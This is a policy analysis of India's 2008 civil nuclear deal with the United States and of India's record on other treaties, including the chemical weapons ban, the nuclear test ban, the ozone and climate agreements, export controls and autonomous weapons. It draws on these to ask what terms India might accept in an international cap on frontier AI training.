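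The weapons programme also competed with the power stations for uranium. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis, 2007), a summary from an American government laboratory, noted that the programme's needs deepened the deficit. Imports would ease that competition without exposing any military site to inspection. India still weighs the two uses together. The state mining company told the 2025 inquiry that the atomic energy department needs to know how much Indian uranium can be mined before deciding whether to put future reactors under safeguards.

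Fuel and weapons don't fully explain why Singh risked his government for the deal. Nuclear power supplied about 3 per cent of India's electricity in 2002, and few prime ministers would take that risk over a fuel shortage in so small an industry. Yet he was ready to resign if his party would not let him go ahead, according to *The Accidental Prime Minister* (2014), a memoir by his former media adviser, Sanjaya Baru. Planners hoped to raise the nuclear share to 26 per cent by 2052, so he may have been thinking of the long term. But he and his colleagues also often spoke about India's standing in the world. After the confidence vote in July 2008, he said the result would help India's efforts to find "its rightful place in the comity of nations", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indian government survives no-confidence vote* reported. His finance minister, Palaniappan Chidambaram, told parliament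 that the government's path would "end India's nuclear isolation" and open the way to becoming an economic superpower, according to Christian Today's *Indian government wins confidence vote*.

Politicians defending a contested agreement naturally appeal to national pride, so these speeches alone are weak evidence. The size of the risk Singh took is better evidence. But recognition and trade came in the same package, and the events of 2005–2008 don't show whether he would have accepted one without the other.

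Washington's interest in China explains why it offered the deal better than why India accepted it. In March 2005 State Department officials told reporters that the United States meant to help India become a major world power and understood the military implications. They did not name China, but the reference was clear. Ashley Tellis, an American scholar who advised the negotiators, argued openly that a stronger India would help preserve a balance of power in Asia. This aim made the Bush administration willing to use its political capital to persuade Congress and the nuclear suppliers, which India could not have done alone.

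The same motive was a liability for Singh, because many Indians did not want their country enlisted against anyone. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, recalls in her memoir *No Higher Honor* (2011) that the Indian side drew back on the eve of the July 2005 announcement. Singh feared he could not sell the deal at home, and she went to his hotel the next morning to persuade him.

### How the deal nearly failed in India

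Retired nuclear scientists appealed to members of parliament in August 2006, while the US Congress was still working on the Hyde Act. They feared that American conditions would restrict India's future research, its reprocessing of spent fuel and its freedom to test nuclear weapons. In reply, Singh told the upper house that month that he would accept nothing beyond the July 2005 statement and the separation plan.

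The 123 Agreement of 2007 gave the scientists much of what they had asked for. It contained American consent in principle to reprocessing and a clause protecting military facilities, and it did not mention nuclear tests. They did not get everything, since the agreement still kept enrichment and reprocessing technology out of ordinary trade. The order of events is consistent with the scientists having influenced the text, and the negotiators knew their objections, but nobody has published a record tying each clause to a particular critic. In November 2007 a group of former military chiefs, officials and scientists wrote to members of parliament in support of the deal.

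The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the main opposition party, called the terms unacceptable and demanded renegotiation and a vote in parliament, although its own government had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then begun the talks with Washington that prepared the way for the deal. Jaswant Singh, who had written the essay on "nuclear apartheid", questioned whether the fuel supply would continue and what would happen if India tested again. The negotiators tried to address the fuel concern with Article 5.6 of the 123 Agreement and the "corrective measures" in the safeguards agreement. On testing, they added the duty to consider whether a changed security environment had prompted either side's actions.

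These answers were partial. In September 2008 Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments that the agreement had not made legally binding, which gave new support to Jaswant Singh's doubt. L. K. Advani, the BJP's leader in the lower house, had hinted in 2007 that Indian legislation might satisfy him, but his party refused to follow him.

The Left parties posed the greater danger because the government depended on their votes, although they had not joined it. World Nuclear News' *India* reported that they objected to the deal's "prohibition" of nuclear tests, although none of the documents contains one. They also feared that the deal would give Washington influence over Indian foreign policy, and this fear had a better basis. India had voted against Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006, and the Hyde Act required the president to report on Indian support for American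 efforts against Iran. Redrafting the 123 Agreement could not have removed that requirement from American law or satisfied a party that objected to closeness with the United States as such.

Singh instead offered to come back to parliament before putting the agreement into effect if the Left let him finish his talks with the IAEA and the suppliers, as he reminded members in the Lok Sabha's *Motion of Confidence in the Council of Ministers* (2008). Indian governments can conclude treaties without a parliamentary vote, so this was a real concession. The Left rejected it, and Singh complained that they wanted a veto over every step of the negotiations (Katyal and Tandon, *275=123*, 2008).

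Singh was also running out of time because, as Knowledge at Wharton noted in July 2008, Bush had only months left in office and India had to hold elections by May 2009. A joint committee of the government and the Left had argued since September 2007 without agreeing. The Left withdrew its support on 8 July 2008, and the next day India took the safeguards agreement to the IAEA. By then Singh had secured votes from the Samajwadi Party, a regional party that had opposed the agreement with the United States. It changed sides after consulting A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a former president of India and missile scientist who supported the deal.

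On 22 July the government won the confidence vote by 275 to 256. It would have lost if ten of its supporters had voted the other way. Members of both camps crossed over, and three opposition members said they had taken bribes to abstain and waved bundles of cash in the chamber, according to The Financial Express' *Indian govt wins confidence vote* (2008). A defeat would probably have delayed the decision until after Bush's term. Singh remained prime minister after the 2009 election, in which his party gained seats and the Left lost more than half of its seats, for reasons that went well beyond the nuclear deal.

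### Uranium arrived quickly

India signed its first contract under the new rules on 17 December 2008, for 300 tonnes of uranium concentrate from the French company Areva, according to a government table published by Newsroom24x7 (2018). Two months later it ordered 2,000 tonnes of natural uranium pellets and a smaller amount of enriched fuel from TVEL in Russia. By December 2017 both companies had delivered almost exactly the amounts of natural uranium ordered.

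India imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Annual generation from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25, about 69 per cent of India's nuclear electricity that year. The eight reactors that still run on Indian uranium, which match the eight that India kept closed to inspectors in 2006, account for 2.4 of the country's 8.78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity.

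India now buys nuclear fuel from Kazakhstan, Russia, Uzbekistan and Canada. The United States is not among the suppliers that the mining company listed for the 2025 inquiry, so the country that did most to open the market has sold India little. Having several sellers has in effect given India the protection it wanted after Tarapur. The American promise to convene friendly suppliers remains a backup, untested because no supplier has cut India off for political reasons since 2008.

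### The American reactors did not

The deal was also meant to start a large expansion of nuclear power in India. Kumar (2026), in *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, counts at least six foreign reactor projects announced in the first wave of agreements, and notes that even governments sceptical of the suppliers' waiver later signed agreements with India. In 2008 the atomic energy department was still aiming for 20,000 megawatts by 2020. India had 8,780 megawatts in 2025, and nuclear power still supplied about 3 per cent of its electricity.

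No American company has built a reactor in India under the deal. Westinghouse is to supply six at Kovvada, in Andhra Pradesh, but in 2025 the site was still in early preparation. In September 2026 Westinghouse was still discussing the project with the Nuclear Power Corporation, according to Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047*. The authorities had acquired about 190 acres to resettle residents. France's plan for six reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, has not got much further. But Russia has four units under construction at Kudankulam, where workers installed the fifth reactor's pressure vessel in June 2026, according to LatestLY's *India-Russia Nuclear Partnership Marks Key Milestone at Kudankulam Unit-5* (2026).

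American companies blame a law that India passed in August 2010. The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act made a plant's operator pay compensation after an accident, up to 15 billion rupees (roughly $160 million), even if it was not at fault. Most countries with nuclear power do the same but largely shield equipment suppliers. India's law let the operator recover its payments from a supplier whose defective parts or poor service had caused the accident. Many members of parliament had in mind the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, whose victims received little compensation. Private manufacturers feared claims they could not insure against.

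Maria Korsnick, who heads the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, said in May 2026 that unresolved liability had prevented significant progress for 20 years, according to The Tribune's *SHANTI Act has opened door for new day*. Her members had an obvious interest in that explanation, and the record suggests there were other obstacles. Russia, with a state-owned supplier, kept building under the same law, while France, with a state-backed supplier, has built nothing. Kumar describes local protests against the projects, and the Nuclear Power Corporation told the 2025 inquiry that its main difficulties were land, resettlement, official clearances, finance and a small pool of contractors. Westinghouse also went bankrupt in 2017. The liability law was probably a serious barrier to American sales, but removing it would not have been enough to get reactors built.

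In December 2025, India replaced both the liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new act lets private companies own and operate nuclear plants. It also removes the operator's automatic claim against suppliers for defects, so such claims depend mainly on the contract. In August 2026, the government published draft rules that require operators to hold insurance or other financial security (Jacob 2026, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*). Korsnick told the journalist Sudheer Pal Singh that American companies would still examine contract terms, recourse, insurance and how India settles disputes before making major commitments (*US nuclear industry to closely follow SHANTI Act implementation in India*).

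The United States got more of what it wanted outside the nuclear industry. American arms sales to India grew from almost nothing in 2008 to more than $20 billion by 2020, by the State Department's count, and India joined the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad. The nuclear deal removed an old grievance, but China's behaviour on the Indian border also gave India its own reasons to move closer to the United States. India kept buying Russian oil, weapons and reactors despite years of American complaints, and did not become the dependent partner the Left had feared.

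### What the non-proliferation critics predicted

Critics of the deal argued that it would weaken the NPT because it gave India the nuclear trade that other countries had earned by forgoing nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that India was never going to join the treaty, so inspecting more of its reactors was a gain. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, took this view.

The worst predicted damage to the NPT has not occurred, and no country is known to have left the treaty because of the deal. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement, but the disputes were over a proposed Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, not the deal. A gradual loss of confidence in the treaty would be harder to detect, and diplomats from non-nuclear states have cited India's treatment as evidence that the rules are relaxed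 for important countries.

The critics' most specific claim was that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons, the worry behind the Hyde Act's annual reports. Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana estimated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) that the prototype breeder at Kalpakkam could also make about 130 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, roughly four times India's production at the time. Tellis answered in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want. He attributed the uranium shortage to slow mining and milling, and said India had chosen to build a small force.

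The imports did free Indian uranium, much as the critics said. Several reactors ran on Indian fuel until they came under safeguards in 2010–11, then switched to imports. Much of the freed uranium evidently went into generating electricity. The output India lost to fuel shortages fell from 7.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 4.3 billion in 2011–12, according to the same government answer that credited the new mines. But a weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power reactors, so a diversion large enough to matter militarily could easily go unnoticed in these figures.

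The breeder was still being commissioned in mid-2025, many years late, so it has not yet borne out the larger estimate. India's arsenal has still grown, from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a nuclear deal, which suggests that regional rivalry would have driven much of India's growth anyway. Neither side of the argument can show what India would have built without foreign uranium.

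The prediction that Pakistan would demand the same terms came true almost at once. The Bush administration refused, citing Pakistan's different record. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan then turned to China, which agreed to build two more power reactors at Chashma and later two larger ones at Karachi. China said these sales were covered by an agreement it had made before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Other members doubted this, but they could not stop the sales and were badly placed to object because the group had just made an exception for India.

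Pakistan also blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, which India had promised in 2005 to support. After a brief agreement in 2009 to begin talks, Pakistan refused to let them proceed. It argued that a ban on new production would make India's advantage in existing stocks permanent, and that the nuclear deal had increased that advantage. Defenders of the deal correctly point out that Pakistan had raised the problem of stocks since the 1990s and that China had sold it reactors before the deal, so the deal is to blame for less of the damage. Even so, Washington gave India an exception without any plan for Pakistan, the neighbour most certain to demand one too, and India has since given up nothing by promising to support the treaty.

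### Conditions the case suggests

Six conditions that might have led India to accept the deal were all present in 2008, so the deal alone cannot show which of them were necessary. They can be checked against other agreements.

1. India accepts inspection only if its military programme stays outside and India decides where the line runs. A treaty under which India opened or destroyed a weapons programme would count against this.
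2. India needs something that other countries can supply sooner than it can produce it at home. If India has accepted costly limits with no such shortage, material need matters less than the nuclear case implies.
3. The legal barriers to what India wants must fall before its permanent obligations begin. India waited for the suppliers' waiver before it signed the safeguards agreement. One would have to drop this condition if India had elsewhere bound itself first in return for a promise.
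4. The terms must raise India's standing, though not necessarily to formal equality. The test is a treaty that offers India real material benefits but places it openly in a lower class. If India signs, recognition was a bonus in 2008.
5. A powerful state must want India's friendship enough to change the rules for it. An exception that India won by itself, or through a coalition of weaker states, would show that it can do without a patron.
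6. The prime minister must be willing to risk office, or the agreement must arouse little opposition. India's record should therefore contain few cases in which a divided coalition accepted a controversial limit under a cautious leader.

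## On what terms has India joined or refused other binding agreements?

The 2008 deal alone does not show which of its terms India needed, so it helps to look at how India responded to other agreements. The most useful pair comes from 1996. On 20 August, H. D. Deve Gowda's coalition government blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva. Two weeks later it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required India to destroy a stockpile it had not yet admitted to owning. Both treaties applied the same ban to all members, but India accepted only one, so equal rules alone were not enough to win its agreement.

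### Chemical weapons: the same ban for everyone

India signed the Chemical Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in January 1993. Members may not make, hold or use chemical weapons, and those with stocks had to destroy them with international inspectors present. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military sites. The host can shield unrelated secrets, but only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection.

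India had two complaints during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first was that the United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every country capable of making them had joined. India and other developing countries saw this as repeating the NPT's unequal treatment of states with and without the weapons. The United States dropped the idea in May 1991. The second complaint was about the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western exporters that restricted sales of chemicals and equipment to countries such as India. In 1992 its members promised to review those restrictions for countries that complied with the convention, but they did not disband the group.

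In June 1997 India declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent, although five years earlier it had promised in a joint declaration with Pakistan never to possess chemical weapons. It finished destroying the stock in March 2009, sooner than some richer countries. Libya, Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline of April 2012, according to a 2024 General Assembly resolution cited in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

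India's membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest evidence that it does not always keep its military programmes closed to inspectors. It gave up a class of weapon and accepted, at least on paper, inspections it could not veto. But the sacrifice was small. Mustard agent dates from the First World War and added little to the defence of a country with a nuclear option, and both China and Pakistan joined the convention in 1997. India's large chemical industry would also have lost some trade if India had stayed out, because members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members. India could also expect influence as a member, since four of the nine Asian seats on the executive council normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries.

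### Nuclear tests: an equal ban with unequal effects

India had wanted a ban on nuclear tests for decades. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, called for a halt to testing in 1954, and in 1993 India and the United States co-sponsored the UN resolution that endorsed negotiations. The resulting draft treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions by anyone.

India objected that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban only test explosions. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains that India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also ban laboratory tests and computer simulations. The five recognised nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests between them and could use the results to maintain and improve their warheads without another explosion. India had carried out one test, so it would lose much more than they would from a ban on explosions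 alone.

India's other demand was a timetable for disarmament. In early 1996 it submitted three working papers proposing to tie the test-ban treaty's preamble and entry into force to such a timetable (Acronym Institute). The five nuclear-weapon states refused. On 20 June India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, warned the conference that the treaty no longer seemed comprehensive or aimed at worldwide disarmament (United Nations, *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks*, 1996). That month India also began to cite its national security and announced that it would not sign.

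The negotiators made matters worse on 28 June by adding a clause under which the treaty could take effect only after 44 listed countries, including India, had ratified it. Ghose replied that no country should lose its right of voluntary consent to a treaty (United Nations press release, 1996). She vetoed the text in August, and its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. At a press conference the next day, India's delegates said they still wanted a comprehensive treaty and would keep pressing for the phased elimination of nuclear weapons (United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). India has never signed the treaty, and it has never entered into force.

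RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American disarmament ambassador, called India insincere and claimed it opposed the test ban only to keep its nuclear option. India's tests of May 1998 make his charge hard to dismiss. India also risked little by asking for a disarmament timetable that the five recognised nuclear powers had already rejected. But its complaint about laboratory testing was accurate whatever its motive, and its resentment predated the negotiations. Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* opens with Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee's complaint in October 1995 that the nuclear powers had "never honoured" their side of the balance India had sought in the NPT.

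India has since followed the test ban in practice without accepting a legal obligation to do so. In October 2026 it told the UN that it was continuing its voluntary moratorium on testing and was ready to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This fits the pattern of 1996, since a no-first-use treaty would bind the other nuclear powers to a policy India already follows.

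A cap on training compute, such as the one in the MIRI draft, could lead to a dispute similar to the one over laboratory tests, because companies that had already trained larger models could keep learning from them.

### Ozone and climate: later deadlines and money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and aerosols. It comes closer to a cap on a useful civilian technology than any other agreement India has joined. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India stayed out at first because rich countries had released most of the CFCs, a few Western companies owned the substitutes, and the protocol offered no reliable way to pay for them.

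Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, pressed for money and technology when the parties met in London in June 1990. The parties approved a fund to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. It would have $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest would run the fund, and either group could block a decision. The parties also promised to transfer substitutes on fair terms.

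Another London clause resembles the supply assurances that India sought in 2006, but it has more legal force. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received the money or technology may notify the other parties. They must then decide what to do, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. In the 2008 safeguards agreement, India got only a reference to "corrective measures", which the agreement does not define.

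India joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1992, more than a year after the protocol's Multilateral Fund began operating. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay Indian producers $82 million to close down CFC production, and they stopped making CFCs for most uses in 2008, ahead of the 2010 deadline. When the parties extended the protocol to another group of refrigerants in 2016, India and a few other countries obtained a later schedule than China and most of the developing world, with a freeze on consumption in 2028 instead of 2024.

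Besides the money, India had a trade reason to join the Montreal Protocol. The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so India would have lost export markets by staying out. But the trade rules were already in the 1987 text, and India joined only after the fund existed. India won these terms alongside China and other developing countries, without a great power as its sponsor, so the kind of sponsor that mattered so much in 2008 is not always necessary.

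India has joined the main climate agreements, but it has never accepted a binding ceiling on its total emissions, which it considers unfair. Industrialised countries have pressed large developing ones to limit their emissions since the 1990s. India answers that it has contributed little to past warming and still emits much less per person than they do. It joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for industrialised countries. It also joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. India promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output, which lets its total emissions rise.

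India defends this arrangement against outside changes. It abstained when the General Assembly voted 141 to 8 for a resolution calling on countries to comply with their climate obligations. Outlook India's *India Abstains on UNGA Resolution on ICJ Climate Opinion* reports that the Indian delegate complained that the text undermined the "sacrosanct architecture" of the 1992 convention. Climate finance has been less dependable than the ozone fund. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020 but didn't reach that level until 2022.

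### Export controls: from target to member

For decades India denounced the groups that restrict exports of sensitive technology as cartels, and it had reason to. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying Russian rocket engines, on the grounds that the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). India was not a member and had not helped write the guidelines.

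India's policy changed with the 2008 deal, under which it tightened its own controls. In 2010 President Barack Obama backed India's membership of all four main groups. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group in January 2018. It has not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, which belongs to that group but not to the other three, has opposed India's entry because India has not signed the NPT.

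The controls restrict what India may sell as well as what others may sell to it, but membership has advantages. Members write the lists by consensus, which gives India a veto over new rules, and belonging helps it present itself as a safe destination for advanced technology. The commitments are also light, since none of the groups rests on a treaty and each government issues its own licences. India did move first, tightening its controls more than ten years before it got a seat, but it could have loosened them again if it had never got one.

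India now uses this membership to justify staying out of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets binding standards for weapons exports. When it abstained on resolutions supporting the treaty in 2024 and 2025, it pointed to its national controls and its part in the Wassenaar Arrangement (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024). In 2013, when states were finishing the treaty, India had complained that exporters could cut off an importer without consequences, the same grievance it had over Tarapur.

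### Autonomous weapons: the nearest case to AI

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. Diplomats have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. India is a party, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the CCW's expert group on these weapons in 2017 and 2018. In 2023, a group of states frustrated with the pace took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution.

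| Vote | For–against–abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee (disarmament), November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156–5–8 | For |

In December 2023, India voted against the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), joined only by Belarus, Mali and Russia. The United States and Pakistan voted in favour, and China abstained. Yet the resolution did not limit weapons. It stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the secretary-general to report on governments' views, according to a United Nations summary of the committee vote.

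The 2024 resolution went further by setting up consultations in New York that were open to every UN member, campaigners and industry, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes. India abstained, as the UN General Assembly's 2024 record shows, and said that parallel processes duplicated the CCW's work. It wanted to keep the subject in a forum that balances "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

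The 2025 text instead called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). India voted for it in committee and thanked the sponsors for trying to meet its concerns (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, 2025).

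India moved from opposition to support in two years without endorsing a ban. The main change was that the text sent the work back to a forum where India has a veto. India also stressed that the expert group was drafting "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be binding.

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) gives that total but not India's vote. A group of seven countries, not led by any major military power, then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November open treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed (CNA's *Nations at UN talks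 on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The conference instead left it to the experts to recommend whether any instrument should be binding. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of regulation and does not mention India. The decision needed consensus, so India cannot have blocked it, and the outcome matches India's 2025 position.

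India has accepted a binding weapons rule from this forum before. Under a CCW protocol on landmines, it stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find and made its existing ones detectable. It has refused to join the separate 1997 convention that bans all anti-personnel mines, citing the defence needs of countries with long borders. India could accept a similar compromise on autonomous weapons that regulates their use without banning possession, though it has not proposed one in these votes.

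### Which terms go with acceptance?

| Agreement | Equal obligations | Compensation | Exemption | Place in the rule-making body | India's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | None for destroying stocks | None | Elected council that favours large chemical industries | Joined |
| Nuclear test ban | Yes on paper, but the five keep their arsenals and test data | None | None | Elected council | Refused |
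| Montreal Protocol | No, developing countries have later deadlines | Fund for agreed extra costs | Temporary delay | Developing countries share half the votes on the fund | Joined after the fund began |
| Climate agreements | No, rich countries have heavier duties | Finance, often late | No binding ceiling for India | Voice in decisions by consensus | Joined |
| MTCR, Wassenaar, Australia Group | Yes among members, but no treaty duties | Easier access to technology | None | Full membership with a veto | Joined |
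| Landmine ban, Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | Some aid, mainly for mine clearance | None | Vote at members' meetings | Refused |
| Autonomous weapons | No treaty yet | None agreed | None agreed | Veto in the CCW, none in the General Assembly | Opposed UN resolution, later backed CCW talks |

India has refused three treaties that set the same rules for every country and joined the Montreal Protocol and the climate agreements, which treat countries differently, so equal obligations do not explain its choices. It objects to inequality mainly when it favors other countries. An AI treaty could therefore give India lighter duties than the United States or China without offending Indian opinion. But a treaty that let those two countries keep what it barred India from ever building would draw the same objection India made to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban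 Treaty in 1996.

Compensation mattered when limits applied to civilian industry. India joined the ozone treaty only after a compensation fund existed, but it gave up its chemical weapons without payment. An exemption seems to matter more when India wants to keep what an agreement restricts. None of the treaties it refused offered an exemption that would have preserved the weapons or freedom of action it cared about, whereas the 2008 nuclear deal let it keep its arsenal.

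India got a seat in the rule-making body of every agreement it joined, but the test ban, which it refused, offered one too. There is stronger evidence that a veto matters to India. It supported work on autonomous weapons once that work returned to a forum that decides by consensus, and it joined the export-control groups as a full member with the power to block changes. The 2008 waiver is an exception, because India accepted the benefit of the suppliers' decision without a seat in their group.

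### Security as a rival explanation

A simpler way to sort these cases is by military effect. India refused or resisted whenever a limit threatened something its armed forces wanted, and joined when it gave up little of military value. This fits the test ban, landmines, the Arms Trade Treaty and the early votes on autonomous weapons. It also explains why the same government could reject one treaty that bound all members equally and ratify another in the same fortnight. India's speeches about discrimination may then be sincere but less important than its military interests.

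In November 2026, India also opposed a UN resolution favouring regional agreements on conventional arms. Pakistan and Belarus sponsored the resolution, which passed with 180 votes, and only India and Israel voted against it (Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?*). The Indian delegate argued that security concerns extend beyond a single region. India has made this argument for years, including in 2024 (Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*). A balance with Pakistan alone would not account for China, so terms that looked equal within South Asia could still leave India weaker.

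Security does not explain why India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, however. India's defence needs made CFCs no easier to give up than in 1987, but the financial terms had changed completely. From this record, security seems to determine whether India will consider a limit at all, while money, timing and influence determine whether it accepts one.

Seven decisions are too few to prove this, and several of the terms arrived together. India got a fund, technology promises and a share of control at the same London meeting, so we can't tell which of them it would have joined without. The decisions also span more than thirty years and governments as different as Deve Gowda's fragile coalition and Narendra Modi's, which took India into the export-control groups. Only the two decisions from 1996 allow a comparison under the same government.

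The security explanation also makes the comparison with AI harder to use. CFCs had little military value and mustard agent had almost no civilian use, so Indian ministers knew whether they were considering a limit on industry or on weapons. The same large AI model can run a customer-service line and help plan a cyberattack. If the government regards a compute cap mainly as a burden on industry, the ozone fund is the better guide to what India would want in return. If the armed forces come to regard frontier models as essential, the test ban is the closer precedent, and compensation alone would probably not be enough to secure India's agreement.

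## What has India said about limiting frontier AI?

Indian ministers spoke about AI governance many times in 2026, but press reports of their speeches and briefings don't record anyone in the government accepting or rejecting a binding limit on frontier models. Ministers also have not said what they would want in return for accepting one. They talk about AI mainly as a civilian technology that India needs more of, which for now makes the ozone fund the closer precedent.

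### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have endorsed the declaration agreed there, as have the European Union and a UN agency (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

The participants agreed to very little that could bind them. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including to describe a charter on sharing AI resources, a collection of safety tools and a network of research institutions. In most cases the participants only "take note" of these initiatives. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation". The text contains nothing about frontier models, training thresholds or inspections.

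Sovereignty comes up once, in the preamble, where the participants promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". Access has its own section, in which the participants say they want AI resources to be affordable enough for all countries "to develop, adopt and deploy AI". The word "develop" extends this to building models as well as using them, so India could quote it in a treaty negotiation against a cap low enough to stop its own companies from training models.

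The declaration is weak evidence of what India itself would sign. Ninety governments had to accept the wording, and the American delegation cautioned against centralised global control of generative AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. The voluntary language may therefore reflect American views as much as Indian ones. The emphasis on access is more clearly India's own, since its ministers regularly repeat it.

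### Modi's "global common good"

At the summit on 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to be a "global common good" that would benefit the world "only when it is shared", as The Indian Express' *Fortune and future in AI, not fear… it’s for global good* reported. He contrasted this with "some countries and companies" that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it confidentially. He didn't name them, but a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had said a day earlier that the United States expected its allies, including India, to build on American AI technology.

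Modi summed up his approach in the acronym MANAV, which means "human". The N stands for national sovereignty, which he defined as data belonging to those who generate it. He also wanted AI to be accessible to all, not a monopoly, and "lawful and verifiable".

Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could use this speech. A negotiator who wanted inspections could cite the call for verifiable AI and the criticism of secrecy. But Modi also argued that open code is safer because millions of young people can improve it, and a treaty that stopped developers from publishing powerful models would conflict with that argument. His definition of sovereignty concerns data, not a right to train models of any size, so it is not an objection to a compute cap.

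On the same day, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Indian developer Sarvam and other companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages, using benchmarks they choose themselves. The commitments have little to do with the dangers of frontier models, despite their name.

### At the UN and in BRICS

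Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior Indian foreign minister, addressed the UN's new dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. He called for human oversight and safeguards against misuse, but said developing countries must close their gaps in capacity before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Taken literally, this would put help with computing and skills ahead of any new rules.

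He also said that the discussion belonged at the UN, described the dialogue as a place for decisions, and warned against letting technology advance faster than diplomacy. He came closer than any other Indian official in 2026 to endorsing collective decisions on AI through the UN, but he did not say what the UN should decide.

The foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, raised access again in September. He told a meeting of Global South countries in New York that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

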